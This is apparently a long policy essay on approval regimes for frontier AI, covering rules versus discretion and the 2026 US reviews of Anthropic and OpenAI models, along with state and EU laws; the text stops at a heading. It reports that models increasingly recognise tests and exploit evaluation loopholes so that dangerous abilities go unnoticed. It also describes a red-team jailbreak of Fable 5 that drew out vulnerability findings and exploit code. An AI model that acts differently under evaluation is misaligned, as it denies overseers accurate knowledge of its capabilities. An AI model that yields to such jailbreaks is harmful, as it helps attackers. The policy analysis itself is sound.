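# Fixed timelines and case-by-case approval for frontier AI deployment

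## Fixed criteria, fixed dates and official discretion

Under an approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI), a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it or a set period passes without objection. Many countries have similar regimes for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, researchers, companies and some members of the US Congress have proposed them for the most capable AI models. The proposals differ in how much they leave to officials' discretion. An authority can publish the tests a model must pass and a deadline for its decision, and commit to both, or it can judge each model individually with no fixed criteria or deadline.

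Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or audio. A law needs a more precise definition. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) sets a threshold of computing power, covering models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A developer can work out before training starts whether its model will exceed that threshold. In June 2026, the US government chose a test of capability instead. Under Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier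 models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

Deployment means making a model available outside the developer, whether to selected partners or to the public. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) places it last of three stages, after the developer has assembled the hardware and trained the model. California's law excludes giving a model to a third party mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, sending a model to an outside tester would count as deployment. An authority that controls only deployment acts late. Smith gives the example of a badly secured computing cluster, from which a rival state could steal a model before any regulator has seen it.

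### How approval differs from notification, disclosure and liability

Under a notification duty, a developer must tell the government what it plans to do but doesn't need approval to proceed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how such a duty might grow. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, and later submit a risk assessment before each run. They might eventually need permission, as companies already do for rocket launches, and officials could block a run only at that stage.

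Disclosure rules require developers to share information about their models with the public or the government. In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and developers with revenues above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. No official has to read any of this before the model is released. Liability rules let a developer release a model when it likes and make it pay if harm follows. Smith traces much of the support for licensing to the worry that some harms from AI would be too severe for a system that responds only afterwards.

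Approval differs from all of these because the regulator both requires the firm to test and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it this way, taking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model. The regulator can insist on particular testing practices because the firm needs acceptable results to win approval. And since the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, the firm tests more than it otherwise might. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the expense to the tests rather than to the regulator's decision.

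Policy discussions often blur the distinction between filing and approval. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance capacity in tiers, counts approval, licensing and filing requirements under a single indicator, although for a company with a finished model, filing a form is very different from waiting for approval.

### Criteria, dates and defaults

In an approval regime, the authority can make two commitments that people tend to conflate. It can publish criteria and commit to approving any model that meets them, and it can commit to giving an answer by a set date. It can make either commitment without the other.

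In 1986 Dallas began to license "sexually oriented businesses", including adult bookshops. A trial court struck out two provisions that gave the chief of police too much discretion, and the city amended its ordinance. The amended version was close to a checklist of the applicant's general qualifications, and it gave the police chief 30 days to approve a licence. But the licence also depended on inspections by other city departments, which had no deadline. In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the licensing scheme was invalid for businesses whose trade the First Amendment protects as speech. The city had largely fixed its criteria, but its 30-day limit meant little while the inspections could go on indefinitely. MTSU's *FW/PBS Inc. v. City of Dallas*, an encyclopaedia entry, places the case in a line of decisions that treat "unbridled discretion"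 and unreasonable delay as separate evils.

The other three combinations exist too.

| | The authority must act by a set date | No date binds the authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Public, binding criteria** | Small changes to existing US mobile-phone masts: federal rules define the permitted changes and give the city 60 days | The Dallas licence: listed qualifications, but inspections with no deadline |
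| **Officials' judgement** | Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold, and government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Maryland's film censorship before 1965: a board judged each film for obscenity, with no time limit |

The executive order is the closest AI example of a time limit without public criteria. It fits that cell imperfectly because developers take part voluntarily and the order expressly rules out reading it as a basis for compulsory licensing.

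A third variable is the default at expiry, which determines whether release becomes lawful or stays barred when the deadline passes. With the phone masts, a request counts as approved if the city does not respond within 60 days. American drug reviewers also work to target dates, but a drug stays off the market if they miss one. If release stays barred, a slow review harms the developer; if release becomes lawful, the public bears any risk the reviewers did not examine. The effect of a deadline also depends on clock stops, which are rules that suspend or restart the period, usually because the authority has asked for more information. A deadline does little to constrain an authority that can stop the clock at will.

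The justices in the Dallas case split over a question related to the default: who must go to court when the authority refuses a licence. In the Maryland case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Court had put that burden on the censor. Justice O'Connor and two colleagues did not extend it to Dallas, reasoning that a film distributor may well give up on a single film, whereas a shopkeeper will fight for the licence that keeps the shop open. Three others would have kept the burden on the city. A frontier developer falls between the two. It has a great deal of money in one model, which is a reason to sue, but it will need approval from the same officials for its next model, which is a reason not to.

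### Rules and standards

Lawyers and economists have long described the choice about criteria as one between rules and standards. A rule fixes what a legal command requires in advance ("no more than 55 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves someone to decide that later ("drive safely"). Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice largely in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what the command means before they act and an adjudicator has to work it out afterwards.

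Rules therefore save work when cases are many and alike. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule takes 1,000 more staff-days to write than a standard and saves 20 staff-days on each application. It breaks even at the fiftieth application. An office that licenses drivers passes that point within days. An office that reviews frontier models may see a handful a year, each with abilities the last one lacked, and if the tests become outdated after ten models, the rule never recovers the time spent writing it. Writing the rule is probably also a lot of work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to get developers to consistently apply risk acceptance criteria (the levels of risk at which they will go ahead). In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour approval regulation, warn that US administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI.

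This reasoning seems to favor standards for frontier AI, but Kaplow also counts the costs of compliance, which could be very large for a frontier developer. If clear criteria keep one company from leaving an expensive finished model idle for a few months, a few cases might be enough to justify drafting them. Kaplow also found that people are more likely to follow the law when they can learn cheaply what it requires before they act. A developer makes many of its safety choices during training, well before any official examines the model.

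The argument also applies far more to criteria than to dates. "Decide within 90 days" is among the easiest rules to write, and it applies to different models as easily as to similar ones. The rarity and variety of frontier releases may be a good reason not to fix criteria in advance, but they are a much weaker reason not to fix a deadline, unless some models need several times as long to examine as others.

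### The commitment problem

Besides cost, another reason to use rules is that an authority free to decide afresh each time has trouble making people believe its promises. The economists Kydland and Prescott made the classic case in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that even a well-meaning government with an agreed goal and good information can do worse by choosing the best action at every moment than by following a rule.

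One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. Once houses stand there, however, the best thing to do is protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. With patents, by contrast, the government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly before an invention exists, but once it exists, everyone else would be better off if the government broke the promise.

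Their algebra needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private parties, and S the social goal, which depends on all four. Private parties look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would take one more effect into account:

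(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of later policy on earlier behaviour. An official with discretion leaves it out, because that behaviour has already happened by the time the official decides.

Let x₁ be what a developer spends on safety while it builds a model, and π₂ the decision on release. Suppose the authority says it will approve any model that passes a certain set of tests. Once the developer has paid for the safety work, the authority loses little by asking for one more study, and it may learn something. A developer who expects this has less reason to do the safety work, as in the patent example. As with the flood plain, an authority may also threaten to refuse unsafe models, then approve a finished one because customers are waiting for it and a foreign rival is about to match it.

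Kydland and Prescott argued that officials should lack discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". They proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see a breach, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. Anyone can tell when an authority misses a fixed date, but a breach of a criterion such as "adequate safeguards" is harder to see. Publishing a promise also doesn't make it binding. Executive Order 14409, for example, states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

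None of this matters if developers would behave the same way whatever they expected from the authority, because ∂x₁/∂π₂ is then zero and the extra term vanishes. Whether the derivative is close to zero for frontier developers is an empirical question.

### What officials learn along the way

The case for discretion is that a reviewer learns things during a review that nobody could have written into the criteria. Kydland and Prescott's partial answer is that a rule can be conditional ("if the test shows A, do B"), so uncertainty alone does not defeat their argument. But a conditional rule covers only the findings that its drafters anticipated.

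Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between not knowing how likely the possible harms are and not knowing what all of those harms are. Drug regulators mostly know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, but AI regulators may face harms without precedent. Carpenter and Ezell recall that supervisors ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Bengio and colleagues describe a further weakness in tests of AI models. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before deployment. An authority required to approve every model that passes its tests would have to approve such a model even if its own staff had become suspicious.

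This is a serious objection to binding criteria, and the remedy of making rules hard to change strengthens it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The objection has less force against binding dates. Reviewers do need time to learn, but a deadline can be long, and if release stays barred by default, they can act on a suspicion they cannot yet prove. However, the developer then depends on their goodwill again.

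### What to compare, and with which industries

The choice of regime could affect where developers build, test and launch their models, how much they spend on safety (x₁ in the algebra), and what they disclose. A company can open a model to users in one country months before another. Developers also know more about their models than any authority does, and a regime can reward them for reporting a worrying result or punish them with delay.

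No country has run a binding approval regime for frontier models long enough to provide much evidence on fixed criteria, fixed dates or official discretion, so writers borrow from drugs, radio spectrum and self-driving cars. In all three, companies have had to wait for official permission before they could operate or sell. Each field's history also bears on the choice. Drug reviewers originally had no deadlines but were later given them, spectrum regulators moved from hearings on the merits of rival applicants to auctions, and American states wrote different permit rules for self-driving cars at the same time.

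Drug approval is the closest match in procedure, but the main difference is that AI models change more than drugs do. A molecule stays the same after approval, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients, whereas a model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and it is not obvious when it has become a new product. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug does no harm if it is never sold, while a thief can use an unreleased model. Drug approval has problems too. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

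Regulators license spectrum mainly to divide up a scarce resource. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and engineers can measure that interference. One company's AI model does not block another's in this way. The history of spectrum licensing is therefore better evidence of how companies behave towards officials with wide discretion than of how to judge whether a product is safe.

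Self-driving cars are technologically closer to AI because they also run on trained models whose failures are hard to predict. But a car does one job in one place, so regulators can count crashes per mile, restrict a fleet to certain streets, and take it off the road soon after problems appear. A frontier model can reach users in many countries on its first day, and if the developer releases the model's weights for download, no authority can recall the copies.

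## How the United States reviewed frontier models case by case in 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of one of its models at the government's request. Officials had no finished procedure for reviewing models, so they worked out what to ask for as they went. Both episodes were over by 9 July, and they provide the fullest record of discretionary review of frontier AI.

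### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

In April, Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell to everybody. The model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, a skill that helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic shared it only with a limited group of companies and institutions (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). By June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only scheme whose members Anthropic chose itself.

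Within weeks, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an executive order. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models before release, without the power to block them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements, and none of the agreements required a developer to wait for the government before releasing a model.

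Bargaining then began over how long the government's access would last. According to a comparison of the May draft of the order with the final text by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with outside partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

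Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and thought little else had changed. The government would still set the criteria for which models counted, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

### What section 3 of the order fixes

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviews. Before deciding that a model is covered, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its model's score.

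Participation in the framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

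| Step | Date in the order | Criterion in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies create the benchmark and the framework | Within 60 days, by 1 August | Not applicable |
| NSA director decides whether a model is covered | None | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Government examines a covered model | Up to 30 days before planned release to trusted partners | None for passing or failing |
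| Government and developer choose the partners | None | General aims only |
| Developer moves from partners to the public | None | None |

The order allows the government to have a model for at most 30 days before partners get it, but does not limit how long partners can then have it before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to partners on 1 October. The government can start work around 1 September. If the partner stage lasts until the end of November, the public gets the model about 90 days after the government did, without anyone exceeding the 30-day limit. Section 3 does not call for a decision at the end of the 30 days, so the limit is not a review clock and has no default at expiry.

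There is a similar gap at the beginning, because the NSA director has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. The developer needs to know this before it can plan the 30 days. It could ask early, while the model is still in training, but the model's capabilities may change before it is finished.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, raised the opposite worry, that the review could be too weak. It identified possible gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the government defines covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that participating companies might face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

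Section 5, near the end of the order, turned out to matter more than the 30 days. It preserves whatever legal authority federal departments already had. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports against a frontier model.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Only a small number of Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, had more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering dangerous requests.

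According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours together trying to break these safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks.

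At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

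The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood from conversations that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code.

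Anthropic was defending its own product, and the directive included no technical argument to weigh against its defence. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report didn't show that Fable 5 had let anyone do something they couldn't already do. The government may have known more, or it may have reasoned that a small hole in the safeguards made a larger one likely. Both are respectable reasons for caution, but Anthropic couldn't tell from either how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be.

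Anthropic emphasized that omission. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also conceded that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so officials had no existing scale they could have applied or published. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

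Access came back in stages. Wingrove and Metz report that officials told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it had addressed the government's concerns, and that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company that it could release Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to "certain trusted partners", but he didn't mention any change for Fable 5, the public version, which remained unavailable. This order makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what it would refuse to do.

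The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the department imposed the controls.

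Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, have technical staff work alongside government evaluators, warn promptly of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. Nobody has published a list of what the government required in return for lifting the controls. When the partial clearance came on 26 June, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get it. Other developers therefore can't tell from this case which of these changes satisfied the government.

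### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that models of that calibre now got this treatment.

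Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. This condition is demanding because no document specifies which parts are relevant.

On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, and that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release but had not expected restrictions this severe. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch that day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the arrangement a little differently, saying the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which describes notification rather than approval. Roytburg and Nolan's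 *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) also reported that customers needed government clearance first, and attributed this to OpenAI.

The hold covered three models of different strength: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available. It also judged that even Sol fell short of "critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. However, OpenAI's tests showed strong gains in cyber capability across all three models when they had more time to reason, which may have been a good reason to hold them all. Because the government had no public threshold at that point, outsiders couldn't tell whether Terra and Luna had exceeded one or were held only because they were introduced with Sol.

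CAISI carried out further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. News came on 7 July that the administration had given the company the go-ahead, and OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he didn't say what they were. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

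### How long the holds lasted

| Model and users | Hold began | Hold ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all users | 12 June | 1 July, access restored | 19 |
| Mythos 5, selected US organisations | 12 June | 26 June, government permission | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), general public | 26 June | 9 July, public release | 13 |

The export controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned a day later. The length of Mythos 5's interruption is harder to measure, because on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign Glasswing partners.

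These delays are short by the standards of most licensing systems, and all of them are shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, so the summer of 2026 is not good evidence that case-by-case review is slow. OpenAI had a fairly good idea of how long it would wait. Altman told his staff that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and it came in 13 days. Anthropic had only the assurance that the controls would end when the government was satisfied.

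The 13 and 19 days measure only the extra delay, and the full reviews began earlier. OpenAI started previewing GPT-5.6 for officials in late May, about six weeks before its public release, and officials had also worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

They also measure different kinds of harm. GPT-5.6 reached the public late, but nobody had built anything on it yet. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was taken down, and some customers presumably already relied on it. A developer can plan for a two-week wait before launch much more easily than for the sudden loss of a product already on sale.

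There were only two episodes, and each had a cabinet secretary's personal attention. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part in the talks with OpenAI. This attention probably shortened the delays, so they are no guide to how long a developer would wait if ten models arrived in the same season, or if the company were too small to get a meeting.

### Official control over the partner lists

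Officials remained involved in choosing users after the public release of GPT-5.6. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. Partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now needed government approval, which the government handled through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

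Executive Order 14409 provides for the government and the developer to "collaborate" on selecting partners, but CNBC's sources described something closer to a government veto. The difference matters commercially as well as legally, because a bank or software company with early access to such a model can look for its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, while a competitor left off the list has to wait.

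### The August framework

On Monday, 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by its deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would begin to use it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, and many people had expected to read it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the government did not have to share a document with the whole world just because it was unclassified.

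Companies saw the document at the White House the next day. There were more than ten, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final version, so they had to rely largely on memory afterwards.

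Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the framework applies to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Several offices would take part, and no single agency would be responsible. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form.

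That last request is sensible, because tests of an early version may miss what the finished model can do. But it also means the review happens when a delay costs the developer most, because the model is nearly ready to sell.

The exemption for open models is substantial because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Axios reported that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

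Even people involved in the process found the definition of a covered model vague. One told Axios that in practice the government was saying to the industry, "you know what I mean". The same article, *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, also listed open questions about how a company should approach the government and who would have access to its model. Developers in the small group in regular contact with officials can ask them these questions. Semafor reported a concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they didn't know enough about it.

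Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and the basis of the controls on Anthropic. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right called for the framework's release. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling".

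The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, ten weeks after its completion, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described what remained unknown. The order already classifies the tests, and there is reason to do so. A detailed account of the cyber benchmark could help developers train models to score below the threshold, and it might show attackers which abilities worry the government most. But these risks are a weak reason to withhold the steps of the procedure, the offices involved or when the 30 days begin.

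Secrecy also weakens the only firm number in the system, the time allowed for a review. If only the government and one developer know when a review started, nobody else can tell whether it took 20 days or 50, and the developer has reasons not to complain.

By early September OpenAI had released Astra, its next major model. Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. Axios mentioned no government hold on it. The framework may have worked as intended, with officials quietly using their 30 days, or the review may have been lighter than the one in June. Outsiders could compare the two cases if the government published its procedure and a list of completed reviews.

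At the end of September the White House added another voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. As the "morally binding" label suggests, it relies on the companies to keep their word.

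### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The White House says it doesn't license AI models. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". On this account, the tests and meetings were voluntary and OpenAI launched when it chose to.

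Critics answer that companies cannot really refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps amount to one. Adam Conner, who wrote both this piece and the October article on the unpublished framework, worries that such a system would let a president favour some companies over others. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion and told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

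The White House's description doesn't fit Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received a legal directive and obeyed it. It might have kept its American users if it could have verified their nationality, but it could not serve its foreign customers until the Commerce Department agreed. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick himself wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Still, Anthropic had launched both models without asking for permission three days before the department acted, which a true approval regime would not have allowed.

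The evidence on GPT-5.6 is more mixed. No public order compelled OpenAI to wait, and the White House is right that the company could lawfully have gone ahead. But OpenAI said at the time that it was limiting the release at the government's request, and Smillie reports that the company, too, described the outcome as a green light. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". It is unlikely to have reasoned that way if it thought it could release the model without consequences.

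Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible but unproven. The request came less than two weeks after the export controls, but OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, and it may have wanted the extra testing or the goodwill anyway. A developer that turned down a review and released a comparable model unharmed would be good evidence for the White House's account, but neither episode includes such a case.

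The executive order doesn't settle the matter either, although the White House official relied on it. Its disclaimer provides only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement, which is narrower than a ban on licensing. The export controls never depended on section 3, so the Commerce Department can still restrict a model the week after its developer declines the voluntary review, even though declining breaks no rule in the order.

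## Frontier AI laws and proposals that publish criteria and dates

Developers can plan around US state and EU laws on frontier AI far more easily than around the federal reviews of 2026. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can tell from these laws what it must file and when, and none of them requires it to wait for permission to release a model. Several proposals aimed at the US Congress go further. Some would let officials stop a release, so their drafters had to decide how to limit that power.

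### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to deploy a model. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to hold a model back. A developer could publish a worrying risk assessment and release the model the same day without breaking the law, as long as the report was truthful and the release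 followed the company's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires similar documents, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. A company that operates in both states will presumably work to the shorter deadline. The legislature's original bill would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have been the only clause in the three state laws that depended on whether a model was safe enough, and developers would have had to guess how a court might interpret "unreasonable".

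Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 with Anthropic's support, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that SB 315 and the other two laws share requirements that Congress should adopt nationally.

These laws are predictable largely because they require disclosure. Anyone can check whether a company published a document by the day it released a model. It is much harder to judge whether the model was safe enough to release, and the states let each developer decide that under its own framework. The states' clear filing rules are therefore weak evidence that anyone could write equally clear rules for approval.

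### The EU's duties and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that the model will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

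Under a voluntary code of practice that several American developers have signed, developers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people's health.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a stronger power than any of the three states has.

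The EU published a full timetable when it adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the main dates for general-purpose models have not changed. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU delayed the start of its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed the start by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

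The delay happened mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. The EU had fixed its dates before finishing its criteria. Companies that gambled on a postponement did better than those that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 and gained little from it. As in Kydland and Prescott's problem, postponing was probably the sensible choice by the time the date came close, but companies will remember it when they plan for the next one. Frontier developers have less reason to gamble, since the EU has so far kept to the dates that apply to them.

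### OpenAI's deadline without a veto

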